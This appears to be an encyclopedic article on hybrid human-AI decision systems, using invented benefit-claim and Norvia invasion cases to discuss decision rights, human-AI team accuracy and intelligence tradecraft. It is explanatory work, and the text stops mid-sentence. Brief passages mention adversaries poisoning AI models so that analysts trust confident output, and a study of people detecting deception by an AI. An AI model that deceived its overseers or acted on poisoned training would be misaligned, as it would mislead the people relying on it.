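# Hybrid human-AI systems for legal and risk decisions

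## What a hybrid decision system is

In a hybrid decision system, people and AI software both contribute to a decision under set rules about who does what. City governments use such systems to divide budgets, regulators use them to choose enforcement targets, and companies use them to score risks and check their own compliance, as Alibašić describes in *Toward a Standards Framework for Hybrid Intelligence Governance* (2026). The arrangements vary considerably, and the differences matter most when someone who loses out from a decision wants to know who made it.

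An invented case illustrates the main forms of hybrid decision system. Ruth Dale, a warehouse worker with a back injury, claims a disability benefit. Anyone who cannot reliably walk 200 metres is entitled to it. Her doctor writes that she can walk that far on good days. The agency's assessor watched her cross a car park without visible trouble. Dale replies that the assessor saw her on a good day.

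In the simplest arrangement, the software advises a human decision-maker. For example, it might process a file and recommend refusal with 70% confidence. A benefits officer then weighs that recommendation along with everything else and may override it.

The agency could instead have the officer and the software judge the claim separately. The officer records an answer before seeing the software's, and a second officer settles the claim if the two disagree. This takes more staff time, but it gives the agency one opinion that the software has not influenced.

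The software can instead draft the decision letter, including its findings and reasons, for the officer to correct and sign. The officer then starts from a finished argument for refusing Dale rather than from the medical evidence.

In a fourth arrangement, the software decides the easy claims and passes the rest to an officer. A claimant whose records all agree gets an answer within seconds. Dale's records conflict, so the software's confidence falls below a threshold the agency has chosen, and her claim goes to an officer. Passing a case to a person under a set rule is called deferral.

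Last, the software may refuse the claim and send the letter, and a person hears the case only if Dale appeals. Until she does, her claim is under full automation, which means the software makes and carries out the decision without anyone at the agency looking at it.

### From symbiosis to hybrid intelligence

The idea behind these systems is much older than the software. In *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (1960), the American psychologist J. C. R. Licklider proposed that people set the goals, choose the criteria and evaluate the results, while computers do the routine work in between. He drew partly on a log of his own working hours, in which about 85% of his "thinking" time went on preparing to think: finding data, plotting graphs and converting other people's measurements into comparable form. He was the only subject, but most lawyers who have prepared a large case would find that proportion familiar.

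Licklider also refused to apply the term symbiosis to some large control systems of his day, in which human operators mainly did what engineers had found infeasible to automate. He suggested calling them "humanly extended machines". An officer who only handles files that the software cannot process works in one. Licklider also expected that in many operations the human and computer contributions would blend so much that nobody could neatly separate them. In his example, a person and a computer both find relevant precedents and reach the same course of action.

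Two years later, the engineer Douglas Engelbart gave the person a more central role. In *Augmenting Human Intellect*, Engelbart (1962) defined augmentation as raising a person's capability to approach a complex problem, understand it and solve it, and he listed attorneys among the people he had in mind. He wanted to improve the whole system of a trained person and their tools, language and methods. He imagined an architect whose computer, the "clerk", draws the building from any angle and works out that one window will throw glare onto the road between 6 and 6:30 on midsummer mornings. The architect decides what to do about the window. People now use the term augmented intelligence for this design, in which software helps a person who keeps the decision.

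The current term, hybrid intelligence, has a stricter meaning. Dellermann, Ebel and colleagues (2019) defined it in *Hybrid Intelligence* as the ability to achieve complex goals by combining human and artificial intelligence, with three conditions. The people and the software must work on the task collectively, so that what each does depends on the other. They must get better results together than either could alone. They must also keep improving by learning from each other. Their example is AlphaGo, the Go-playing program from the AI company DeepMind, which learned from the moves of human experts and later played moves that professionals learned from.

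Few working systems would meet this definition. *Conceptualization and Framework of Hybrid Intelligence Systems* (2020) objects that the learning condition excludes most systems that use both human and machine intelligence. It gives the example of Teachable Machine, a tool that lets ordinary users train a classifier, which improves without the user learning anything new. Requiring better results causes a different problem. Dale's agency would have to run an experiment to find out whether its own system was hybrid, and the system could stop counting as hybrid after a bad year. For legal and risk decisions, it is more practical to define a hybrid system by what the human and the AI each do, and to measure its performance separately.

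In *A Research Agenda for Hybrid Intelligence*, Akata, Balliet and colleagues (2020) define hybrid intelligence as a combination of human and machine intelligence that augments people instead of replacing them and achieves goals that neither people nor machines could reach alone. Their definition does not include mutual learning, but they list adaptation as one of four research problems, alongside collaboration, responsibility and explanation. They also say software should model what its human partners believe and intend, a form of reciprocity that goes well beyond a person correcting a program's mistakes.

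### Neighbouring terms

Writers disagree about how hybrid and augmented intelligence relate. Akata and colleagues include augmentation in their definition of hybrid intelligence, while Alibašić treats augmented intelligence as a separate idea, a tool that amplifies a person's abilities. The two overlap in practice. Software that advises Dale's officer is part of a hybrid decision system and is also augmented intelligence, since the officer still makes the decision. An agency that lets software settle the easy claims also has a hybrid decision system, but the software isn't augmented intelligence for those claims because no officer decides them.

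"Human in the loop" describes a position that somebody occupies. The law professors Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, define such a human as an individual involved in a single, particular decision made together with an algorithm. They contrast this with a company whose software scans applicants' résumés and video interviews and rejects the weak ones with no human review or oversight. There the humans are "off" the loop. Some writers add a person "on" the loop, who oversees the system as a whole. The glossary in the US National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) applies that label to systems too fast or too busy for anyone to catch errors beforehand, though a supervisor may still be able to switch the automation off or change how it behaves. (Engineers also speak of humans in the loop when they mean people who label data or help train a model, which is a different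 job.)

Crootof and colleagues define a person as in the loop even if that person merely rubber-stamps the software's output. They chose this definition deliberately, because laws regularly put people into automated processes without ensuring that they can do what lawmakers hoped. Other scholars require the person to have some meaningful influence, and legal requirements are a separate question. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) adds that human-in-the-loop set-ups often fail for reasons outside the human's control.

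Crootof and colleagues call their own definition misleading because it draws attention to one person and away from everyone else who shaped the outcome. In their elevator example, no human is in the loop if the elevator's task is to move up and down on request, but the passenger is in the loop if the task includes choosing the floor. Similarly, the manager at Dale's agency who set the confidence threshold for deferral may affect more claims than any officer does, but takes no part in deciding them.

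Computer scientists also call a program hybrid when it combines techniques, such as a neural network that extracts facts from documents and hand-written rules that apply a statute to them. Such a program could refuse Dale's claim with no human involvement. The National Academies glossary uses "hybrid architectures" in this sense. *Hybrid Approaches to Legal Technologies*, a journal's call for papers with a 2026 deadline, uses "hybrid intelligence" to cover both these programs and systems that combine people with AI.

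### Four types and where they blur

Alibašić sorts the arrangements into four types.

| Type | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Sequential advisory | Software produces a recommendation, classification or score; a person evaluates it independently and decides | Software flags a compliance anomaly; a compliance officer investigates and chooses the response |
| Parallel assessment with reconciliation | A person and the software assess the same situation independently; a set process resolves any difference | An emergency manager and a threat model each assess a flood risk |
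| Integrated co-production | Each supplies a part of the decision that the other could not | A model generates budget scenarios; a city manager selects one, changes it and authorises it |
| Fully automated with later review | Software decides and acts; a person may review the outcome afterwards | Software blocks a transaction; the account holder appeals to a human reviewer |

The advisory type is the most problematic. It assumes that the person evaluates the advice independently, which Alibašić accepts may not happen. He distinguishes advice that merely informs a decision from advice that substantively shapes it, and says the difference depends partly on automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, even when other evidence contradicts it. He cites Parasuraman and Riley, who found that people routinely defer to automated recommendations under time pressure,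 mental load and complexity, and Goddard and colleagues, who found that knowing about the bias is not enough to counteract it.

So one cannot tell from a procedure manual which type of system an office is running. One officer reads the doctor's letter, forms a view of Dale's claim and then looks at the recommendation. The officer at the next desk reads the recommendation first and then searches the file for anything that rules it out. The manual would describe their jobs in the same way. Counting how often each officer agrees with the software would not separate them either, because both would usually agree with it if it is usually right. The difference is more likely to show in cases where the software is wrong.

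Alibašić concedes that the automated type is not hybrid when the first decision is made, although the appeal may be if the reviewer consults the software again. Drafting has no settled place in his scheme, because a letter that an officer has rewritten looks like co-production, while one that the officer signed unread is close to full automation. Sorting claims by difficulty mixes types, with easy claims under one and hard claims under another, and he deals with this through the confidence thresholds in his proposed standards. He also notes that the same budgeting software makes a different system depending on whether a city's analysts review every recommendation or only the outliers.

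### The steps inside a decision

Much of this blurring comes from treating a decision as one act, when a legal judgement contains at least six. The officer first finds the facts: how far Dale can walk, how often, and whether to believe the doctor or the assessor. Next, the officer fits the facts to the law's categories, for example by deciding whether 200 metres with a stick and two rests counts as walking. The officer then interprets the rule, because "reliably" could mean on most days or whenever Dale needs to. The fourth act is applying the rule. If "reliably" means on most days, and Dale manages the distance on only two days in seven, she qualifies. The officer may also have discretion, such as whether to backdate the payments or forgive a late form. Finally, the officer gives reasons, which Dale needs if she is to accept the result or appeal against it.

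Officers usually have to return to earlier steps. An officer who decides that "reliably" means "on most days" must go back and count the days, which nobody had thought to do. If the officer has been working from a software summary of the medical record, the summary may have left out the dates. When software writes the reasons for a decision after the officer has made it, those reasons may be good but not the ones the officer relied on.

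A risk decision follows different steps. Suppose the same agency wants to pay new claimants before checking their identity. Its staff first identify the risk, which is that some applicants will use stolen identities. With 10,000 new claims a year, a 2% rate of fraud and an average loss of £3,000, they estimate that the agency will lose £600,000 a year. They then compare that figure with the agency's risk appetite, the amount and kind of risk that its leaders have agreed to accept. If the leaders have agreed to accept a loss of £400,000, the agency has to treat the risk, perhaps with a quick identity check that halves the loss, or drop the plan.

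Software is an obvious candidate for making the estimate. Leaders still have to decide how much fraud to tolerate in order to pay people quickly, because that is a choice about values that can't be settled with data. But the estimate can still determine the outcome. At a fraud rate of 1.3%, the expected loss would be £390,000, and the plan would go ahead with no change to the risk appetite. Risks that nobody identified at the start are never estimated.

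### Decision rights and influence

A decision right is the recognised authority to settle a matter, but influence over how it is settled can lie elsewhere. Economists distinguished the two in human organisations well before anyone applied the distinction to AI. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) separates formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, the effective control over decisions.

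In their model a principal, say a chief executive, holds the right to choose a project, and a subordinate recommends one. The principal learns what the projects are worth with probability E, and the subordinate does so with probability e. An informed principal picks her own favourite. An uninformed one accepts the subordinate's proposal, because choosing blindly could turn out worse. Her expected payoff is

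E·B + (1 − E)·e·α·B − g(E)

where B is the value to her of her favourite project, α is the fraction of B she can expect when the subordinate gets his favourite instead, and g(E) is what it costs her to inform herself. The subordinate has real authority whenever he is informed and she is not, which happens with probability (1 − E)·e.

Dale's officer corresponds to the principal, and the software to the subordinate. In an invented example, the officer studies one file in five closely, and the software has a usable recommendation for 90% of files. The software then effectively decides 0.8 × 0.9, or 72%, of the claims, although the officer signs all of them. If the officer studied half the files closely, that share would fall to 45%. Aghion and Tirole list overload and urgency among the conditions that give subordinates real authority, and benefits offices tend to have a lot of both.

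The model fits a claims program imperfectly, because the model's subordinate has private interests and works harder when he expects to get his way, and neither is true of the program. But a program's recommendations can conflict with the agency's aims, for example if its developers trained it on years of over-strict refusals, and a low α represents that well enough. Rubber-stamping also need not be a mistake in this model, since a busy officer with a good adviser may do best by accepting what she has no time to check. Automation bias, by contrast, is a failure of judgement in which the officer accepts the output despite available evidence against it.

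Recent papers apply the distinction to AI. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) argues that a system which proposes the options and frames the trade-offs can acquire real authority while managers keep the formal sign-off. *Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation* (2025) suggests that software may also gain informal authority because users believe it is more competent than they are, whether or not it is. *From Automation to Augmentation* (2026) holds that the allocation of decision rights determines whether AI augments human judgement or replaces it. This claim is more plausible because the paper looks at practice as well as the rights on an organisation chart, including whether the software's output goes to the worker doing the task or to a supervisor, and whether frontline staff may act on it themselves.

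According to *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (2026), a person's approval is only a formality unless they can inspect the relevant evidence and objections, ask for further checks, and actually override the recommendation or escalate it. An officer who has four minutes per file and sees one recommended outcome on the screen can do almost none of this, even though they have the right to decide Dale's claim.

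## How well people and AI perform together

Suppose Dale's agency tests its system on a thousand old claims whose correct outcomes it knows. Officers working alone get 70% of them right, the software alone gets 85%, and officers who see the software's recommendation get 80%. Seeing the recommendation improves the officers' accuracy by ten percentage points. But synergy requires a combined result better than both the person alone and the AI alone, and there is none here because the software makes fewer mistakes on its own.

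If the law requires an officer to decide, the useful comparison is between officers who use the software and officers who work without it. An agency that is free to automate also needs to compare officers who use the software with the software alone, but most researchers don't test the software by itself.

### What the experiments show on average

*AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) is the largest collection of evidence, a meta-analysis of 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers on generative AI. An effect size puts results from different experiments on a common scale. The paper uses Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation (the typical spread of individual scores), with a small correction for experiments with few participants. If test marks have a standard deviation of 10, a g of 0.5 means the averages differ by 5 marks.

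People working with AI outperformed people working alone by g = 0.53 (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.61). On the officers' test, that is about five marks, enough to lift an average officer above roughly 70% of unassisted colleagues. But the combinations did worse than the better of the human or the AI alone, with g = −0.35 (−0.52 to −0.18), or three and a half marks. Only 171 of the effect sizes, from 54 experiments, allow this second comparison. Vaccaro and colleagues acknowledge that those experiments may differ from the rest in ways that matter.

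AI agents did nearly all of the review. They started with 1,759 papers, followed citations forwards and backwards until they had 15,495, then narrowed these to 2,403 based on their abstracts and 420 based on their full texts. The review included only peer-reviewed experiments in English that measured how well people performed, which excluded the many studies that measured only whether people liked the software. The statistical model treats several results from one experiment as related, so a study that reports ten outcomes does not count as ten studies.

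The automation may have introduced errors. The three researchers checked 30 papers at each stage themselves, but regard this only as a sanity check. They also had an AI model from a different family recheck 30 papers per stage. Its decisions matched 90% of the originals on abstracts and 83% on full texts, and it found no errors in the means, standard deviations or sample sizes. This is reassuring about the numbers, although two models can misread the same paper in the same way.

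The direction of both results seems more reliable than their size. When Vaccaro and colleagues removed eight outlying experiments, the effect shrank from −0.35 to −0.20 but stayed clearly below zero. On the other measure, smaller experiments reported larger gains, which can happen when small studies with weak results go unpublished. The results also vary widely. More than 90% of the variation reflects real differences between experiments rather than chance, so the average poorly predicts the result in any particular benefits office.

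The same researchers had found this pattern in experiments from before generative AI became common. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Human-AI combinations did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the human or the AI did better alone (g = −0.23). The two meta-analyses share almost no studies, so the new one replicates the overall pattern. It doesn't show that teams have got worse since, because the confidence intervals overlap and the tasks differ.

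### When combinations do better

In Vaccaro and colleagues' 2024 data, people and AI together outperformed either alone when the people were better at the task than the AI (g = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54). One research team used the same experimental design for several tasks, two of which show this contrast. People alone scored 55% at spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. People alone scored 81% at identifying birds, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. That would fit both results, but nobody has tested it across the whole set of studies.

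The new analysis breaks down results by relative ability only for the human-AI team's gain over the human alone. That gain was larger where the AI was better than the human, as one would expect, since a weak performer has more to gain from a strong adviser. The AI outperformed people mainly in decision tasks, where people choose from a fixed set of options. Most legal and risk judgements end in such a choice. On tasks that involved creating something, people and AI performed about equally.

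The 2026 analysis found better results on both measures when people and AI handled different parts of a task. The 2024 analysis had little evidence on this because only three of its experiments had assigned separate parts in advance. In more than 95% of the systems it covered, the AI gave input and a person then made the final decision.

The two analyses differ on explanations. The 2024 analysis found that they made no significant difference, while the 2026 analysis found a larger gain over the human alone when the AI explained its answer. A larger gain doesn't necessarily mean better judgement, because explanations may simply lead people to agree with an AI that is usually right. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) found weak evidence of this in one experiment. Participants who saw explanations mostly agreed with correct predictions but recovered least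 often from incorrect ones, though the differences between formats were small enough to be due to chance.

All these moderator findings are exploratory. Vaccaro and colleagues tested each feature separately and did not correct for the number of tests, and the features tend to occur together. For example, experiments that divided the labour may also have used better software or more motivated participants.

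### Why a reviewer can lower accuracy

It seems odd that adding a competent person to a good system should make it worse. Simple arithmetic shows how it happens. Take a yes-or-no question, such as whether a claimant qualifies for a benefit. Let a be the share of cases the AI gets right, o the share of its right answers that the reviewer wrongly overrides, and d the share of its wrong answers that the reviewer catches. Then

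team accuracy = a(1 − o) + (1 − a)d

Team accuracy is the share of cases where the AI is right and the reviewer accepts its answer, plus the share where the AI is wrong and the reviewer corrects it. If the AI is 90% accurate and the reviewer overrides 10% of its right answers and corrects half of its wrong ones, team accuracy is 0.81 + 0.05, or 0.86. Over 1,000 claims, the reviewer corrects 50 of the AI's 100 mistakes but overrides 90 of its 900 right answers, so 40 more claimants get the wrong result than if the AI had decided alone.

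This reviewer isn't careless. She just has nine times as many right answers to spoil as wrong ones to catch. To improve on the AI, she needs (1 − a)d to exceed a·o, which rearranges to

d / o > a / (1 − a)

To improve on a 90% accurate AI, a reviewer must catch its errors at more than nine times the rate at which she overrides its right answers. If she still catches half the errors, she can override no more than about 5.5% of the right answers. More than half of her overrides must therefore be correct, but at present only 50 out of 140 are.

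The table keeps the reviewer the same and changes the software.

| AI accuracy | Team accuracy (o = 0.1, d = 0.5) | Effect of review, in points | Ratio d/o needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 74% | +14 | 1.5 |
| 70% | 78% | +8 | 2.3 |
| 80% | 82% | +2 | 4 |
| 90% | 86% | −4 | 9 |
| 95% | 88% | −7 | 19 |
| 99% | 89.6% | −9.4 | 99 |

Her own ratio is 5, so she starts to do harm once the software passes about 83%. In practice she would probably change her habits as the software improved. She might override less, which would help, but the remaining errors might be harder to spot.

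In *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025) reach the same condition by counting outcomes. The team beats the AI only if correct overrides outnumber wrong ones. They also derive a limit that an office could check without knowing which decisions were right. If the AI is 90% accurate, a reviewer who accepts less than 80% of its recommendations must do worse than the AI, because she overrides more than 20% when only 10% are wrong, so most of her overrides are mistakes. Accepting more than 80% makes improvement possible but doesn't guarantee it. A reviewer who can't tell good recommendations from bad ones never improves on the AI, however often she overrides it.

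### Overrides in practice

*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) compared people's accuracy before and after they questioned an AI. The questions covered contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Each of the 192 participants, none with specialist knowledge, got four questions, chosen so that the AI had answered exactly three correctly. Participants got 55% right alone and 71% after questioning the AI, still below the AI's own 75%.

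The experiment's figures allow a rough estimate of o and d. Participants ended up with the right answer on 72 of the 192 questions that the AI had got wrong, so d was about 0.38. Their overall accuracy of 71% implies that they rejected about 18% of the AI's right answers, so o was about 0.18. The ratio of d to o was therefore about 2, and participants needed a ratio of 3 to match the AI's 75% accuracy. The estimate of d overstates how well they caught errors themselves, since in 20 of those 72 conversations the AI switched to supporting the right answer. The model was GPT-3.5, which is now very old, so the experiment is better evidence about how people review AI answers than about how good AI is at law.

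In a study by Recchia and colleagues, half of the participants first read the AI's arguments for both possible answers. They did better than the others on the questions the AI got wrong, but there was no clear improvement overall. *Fine-Grained Appropriate Reliance* (2025) reports a similar shortfall in fact-checking, where 233 participants averaged 66% accuracy with advice from an AI that was 70% accurate.

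Help from AI can make people more accurate where the AI is right but less accurate where it is wrong. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people on tasks such as spotting deception by an AI or deciding whether a planned action was unsafe. Groups of three, voting without assistance, were right on 62.5% of the items, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet was right on 65.3%. The groups were right on 37% of the items Sonnet got wrong, and wrong on 24% of the items it got right. When people saw three candidate answers from Sonnet with reasons for each, they were right on only 21% of the items Sonnet got wrong, and wrong on about 16% of the items it got right. Overall accuracy barely changed, at 61.7%.

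Overall accuracy rose to 64.5% with a second method, in which Google's Gemini split each question into parts and filled in most of the answers. But people still corrected only 22% of the model's errors, compared with 36% without help. An agency that tracked only overall accuracy would have considered this a success. On detailed plans for unsafe actions, accuracy fell from 89.7% to 81.2% with the first method and 84.9% with the second, while accuracy on safe plans rose. These comparisons between conditions don't prove that the assistance caused the whole change.

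In the same data, always picking the right answer when either the unaided group or Sonnet had it would give 78% accuracy, the most that choosing between them could achieve. Shi and colleagues tried 260 set-ups for choosing between the human and AI answers, mostly by comparing how confident each was. Even with the best rule for each, the average result was 0.3 points below the better single source.

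*A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) proves that any fixed rule for combining two parties' probability estimates can do worse than the less accurate party, unless it in effect always follows the same party. Averaging the estimates, taking a majority vote and trusting the more confident party can all have this result. Such rules can still work well on the cases an office actually gets. The paper suggests a modest role for the second party, correcting only obvious errors. In the formula, this lowers d but keeps o close to zero.

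### Does this favour full automation?

If human review makes the AI's decisions less accurate, the simplest remedy is to stop reviewing them. The argument gets stronger as the software improves, because the break-even ratio rises without limit. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) discusses an example from medicine, in which physicians scored 74% on a test of diagnostic reasoning without GPT-4 and 76% with it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

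The argument for automating applies only where somebody has shown that the AI is better on the cases in question. The g of −0.35 compares teams with the better of the human and the AI, which was sometimes the human, so it is not evidence for automating tasks that people do better. Where the AI is better, I think the argument needs a better answer than "keep a human in the loop".

One reply is that people want more from a decision than accuracy. Dale may reasonably want somebody with authority to hear her out, and Vaccaro and colleagues accept that the gain over the human alone is a sensible measure where legal, ethical or safety reasons rule out full automation. But in the example above, human review leads to 40 extra wrong decisions per 1,000 claims, and an agency that chooses it for legitimacy should know that figure. The reply also holds only if the officer actually reviews the claims.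 Margondai and colleagues cite Green's 2022 survey of 41 government policies on human oversight of algorithms, in which Green concluded that people largely cannot do the job those policies give them, and that the policies can create a false sense of security about flawed systems.

Another reply is that the formula counts every mistake equally. Suppose the officer reviews only refusals, so that each correct override rescues someone who was wrongly refused and each wrong one pays someone who doesn't qualify. If a wrongful refusal does L times as much harm as a wrongful payment, review is worthwhile when

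L(1 − a)d > a·o

With the earlier numbers, 50L must exceed 90, so L must exceed 1.8. Many people would say that leaving a disabled person without income is more than 1.8 times as bad as an undeserved payment, and on that view the officer does good while lowering accuracy. This is a strong reply, but it depends on reviewers catching the severe errors, and they may not. In the study by Shi and colleagues, people with AI assistance missed more of the unsafe plans, which were the cases that mattered most.

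The formula also assumes that everyone agrees on the right answer. Researchers choose tasks where this is roughly true, and Shi and colleagues included only datasets whose answers were at least 90% reliable. But people disagree even about simple facts. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026) checked 50 statements from a fact-checking database. They disagreed with the official label on three and found too little information to judge another three. Dale's claim depends partly on what "reliably" means. If the agency scores its software against past officers' decisions, a 90% accuracy rate means 90% agreement with those officers, including any who were too strict. This equally weakens the accuracy case for automation and any claim that the officers are more accurate.

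Finally, a person may have information the software lacks. In the fact-checking experiments by Agarwal and colleagues, people could search the web and GPT-4o could not. When GPT-4o estimated a 50% chance that a statement was true, people who saw that estimate classified 62% of such statements correctly. When the AI decided the cases where it had high confidence and people decided the rest, accuracy was 74.9%, compared with 73.3% for the AI alone and 72.3% for people who decided every case with its help.

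That advantage can disappear. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that with GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026, the best division of cases between people and AI would be only negligibly more accurate than full automation. Recchia and colleagues discuss an earlier experiment in which people with AI beat both people alone and AI alone. They say its participants may have done well partly by answering what they already knew and deferring to the AI on the rest, which helps less as models know more.

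However, encyclopedia facts are easy for the software because they are already written down. Improving the model won't reveal how far Dale walks on a bad day if nobody has asked her. An officer can ask her, and the agency could then give her answer to the software too.

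## Dividing a task into steps: intelligence analysis

In Vaccaro and colleagues' 2026 analysis, people and AI tended to do better when they handled different parts of a task. Intelligence agencies already divide their work into steps. In the traditional intelligence cycle, officers collect information, process it, analyse it and deliver a finished report to policymakers. US agencies have relied on this cycle for more than 80 years, according to *Emergent Intelligence* (Grunspan, Smith and VanderVeen, 2025). Software could do some of the steps and an analyst the others. But each step starts from the output of the one before, so the analyst can mistake an early software error for evidence.

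### One question from collection to review

Suppose the army of Norvia, an invented country, has moved 400 trucks to its border with Estmark and announced an exercise. A policymaker in Washington asks whether Norvia will attack within three months. The table shows one way to divide the work in an augmented workflow, where the analyst makes every judgement.

| Step | Software | Analyst | Mistake that later steps inherit |
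|---|---|---|---|
| Collection | Schedules satellite passes, gathers public posts | Decides what would answer the question and requests it | Nobody photographs the railway that carries the fuel |
| Translation | Transcribes and translates calls | Checks important passages against the recording | An ambiguous word becomes a definite one |
| Filtering | Ranks messages and drops most of them | Defines the topic and reads what is left | A relevant message reaches nobody |
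| Forming hypotheses | Suggests explanations | Adds, removes and rewords them | The true explanation is not on the list |
| Weighing sources | Compares dates and wording | Judges access, motive and possible deception | One source counts as two |
| Judging confidence | Calculates a probability from stated assumptions | Chooses the likelihood and says how firm its basis is | A precise figure hides thin evidence |
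| Drafting | Writes text and adds references | Decides on the main message | A caveat drops out |
| Review | Compares the draft with written standards | Tests the argument, then approves or returns it | The reviewer checks the prose and misses the evidence |

The CIA already uses software for much of the work in the early steps. The Aspen Institute (2024) says the agency uses AI to sort, translate and transcribe material so analysts can get through it quickly, and gives the OSIRIS platform as the most vivid example.

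Collection limits every later step. If the United States has no source close to Norvia's president, none of those steps can recover what the president told the generals in private. *Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026) observes that work on improving intelligence with AI has focused on analysis, although better analysis cannot make up for a question nobody asked a source.

Translation errors are hard to spot in later steps. In one intercepted call, a Norvian officer says that something starts on the 9th, using a word that covers both exercises and combat operations. The software translates it as "operation". An analyst who knows the language could catch this by playing the recording, but nothing in the English text gives her a reason to. If the software showed both readings, she would at least know that the officer might have meant an exercise.

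The problem with filtering is that it discards some relevant messages. Suppose US agencies intercept 50,000 Norvian messages in a week, and 50 are relevant to the question. A filter that keeps 90% of the relevant messages and 1% of the rest leaves about 545 to read, 45 of them relevant. The five lost messages are unlikely to be a random sample of the relevant ones. If developers trained the filter on earlier crises, it will tend to miss messages about whatever Norvia is doing differently this time.

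The list of hypotheses can change the answer before anyone weighs the sources. Before the trucks moved, the analyst put the chance of an attack at 20%, of a bluff to win concessions at 20%, and of a genuine exercise at 60%. She thinks a convoy this large would be 90% likely before an attack, 90% likely in a bluff and 30% likely in an exercise. Multiplying each pair of figures gives 0.18, so each explanation now has a one in three chance. If the software had listed only an attack and an exercise, with starting chances rescaled to 25% and 75%, the same convoy would have raised the chance of an attack to 50%.

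More evidence of the same kind would make this worse, because a bluffing army tries to look like one preparing to attack. Software that lists the hypotheses can gain what Aghion and Tirole call real authority, even over an analyst who has time to check, because she may weigh the listed options carefully and never notice that one is missing.

Next, an official in Norvia's defence ministry, whom the CIA has recruited, reports that field hospitals are stocking blood. The analyst considers this three times as likely if an attack is coming as if one is not. The odds of an attack go from 1:2 to 3:2, or 60%. Then an allied intelligence service passes on the same news. If the ally heard it from somebody else, the odds triple again to 9:2, or 82%. If the ally heard it from the same official, the chance is still 60%. Software can compare the two reports for shared wording, but allies protect their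 sources' identities, so the analyst may have to ring a counterpart and ask.

Norvia's president has also said in public that Estmark has no right to exist. An article in War on the Rocks, a national security outlet, argues that analysts have too often dismissed such rhetoric as posturing. Analysts have to weigh it against a country's military capabilities, its past behaviour and its leaders' incentives to bluff. A program could apply almost any weighting to these factors, so somebody has to choose one.

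By the time the software drafts the report, "an official says a colleague saw the order" may have become "an official reports the order". A reviewer who reads only the draft can't detect this change. A program that checks drafts against written standards may also fail to detect it, because the draft has a reference, a paragraph on alternatives and a suitable word for the probability.

### What a finished report must contain

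The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) oversees the US intelligence agencies. Its *Analytic Standards* (2015), known as Intelligence Community Directive 203, sets nine standards of tradecraft, meaning good analytic method. Reports must describe the quality and credibility of their sources, including whether an adversary may be hiding or faking something. They must separate information from the analyst's assumptions and judgements, assess plausible alternatives, and explain any change from earlier reports. The remaining standards concern uncertainty, relevance, clear argument, accuracy and the use of visual material.

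Directive 203 defines "almost no chance" as a probability of 1–5%, "very unlikely" as 5–20%, "unlikely" as 20–45%, "roughly even chance" as 45–55%, "likely" as 55–80%, "very likely" as 80–95% and "almost certain" as 95–99%. With three hypotheses and one source, an attack should be described in the Norvia report as "likely", at 60%. If the list omits the bluff and the official is counted twice, the odds become 9:1 and the wording becomes "very likely", at 90%, but the policymaker would not see either mistake in that sentence.

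The directive also separates the likelihood of an event from the analyst's confidence in that judgement, which depends on factors such as the quantity and quality of the sources and how well the analyst understands the topic. A report must not put a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence. The analyst would write that Norvia will likely attack, and then, in a separate sentence, that she has low confidence in this because so much depends on one official. A program that outputs only "60%" gives a likelihood but no confidence level, and the same figure could come from one source or from twenty.

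Analysts do not always follow the scale. A former analyst writing in The Cipher Brief, an intelligence and national security outlet, recalls that only a tiny percentage of the thousands of assessments they wrote or edited used the directive's framework. The analyst finds the framework restrictive and uses "quite unlikely" to mean less than 30% of the time, which matches none of the official bands. This is one person's impression and nobody has counted, but it is a reason not to compare software with an ideal analyst who follows every rule.

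AI output does not fit neatly into the directive's categories of information and judgement. If software summarises 45 intercepted messages in a paragraph, the analyst will probably cite that paragraph as information, although it depends on judgements about which messages mattered and what they meant. The Belfer Center (2024), a research centre at Harvard, examined whether AI could meet the standards on separating information from judgement and on analysing alternatives. It called for an update to Directive 203 to make clear who owns the analysis. According to ODNI's page on the *IC Analytic Standards*, the last revision was in June 2023, before that report.

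Agencies have a separate standard for citing public and commercial information, including AI-backed services, according to the trade publication Executive Gov. The Cipher Brief's *AI Is Speeding Up Intelligence but Not the System Around It* lists harder questions that analysts now face in practice and that are still open, including how much confidence to attach to a machine's findings and how to distinguish AI synthesis from human judgement.

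### Why accuracy is hard to measure

Dale's agency could test its software on a thousand old claims, but an intelligence agency can't do this so easily, partly because the people it studies are trying to mislead it. If Norvia's generals learn which signs the software weighs most heavily, they can stage or hide those signs, so the software's good record in past crises may not last. They could also attack the software itself. *AI+Intelligence Summit*, by the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a US policy organisation, describes an April 2026 conference where speakers discussed adversaries who manipulate AI models. The speakers worried that automation bias would lead people to trust a confident but poisoned output.

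Analysts also can't always tell when evidence is missing. *The Promise and Peril of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) argues that any issue worth an intelligence analyst's attention is uncertain, with partial and often contradictory information. It quotes former CIA director Michael Hayden: "If it were a fact, it wouldn't be intelligence." If US agencies intercept no order to attack, there may be no order, or the generals may be sending it by motorcycle.

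Analysts may learn the right answer late or never. Suppose three months pass without an attack. Norvia may have been bluffing, or its president may have planned an attack and dropped it after Washington published the satellite photographs. In the second case, the warning was correct but prevented the attack that would have confirmed it.

Even a clear outcome says little about a single forecast. Forecasters often use the Brier score, which for a yes-or-no question is

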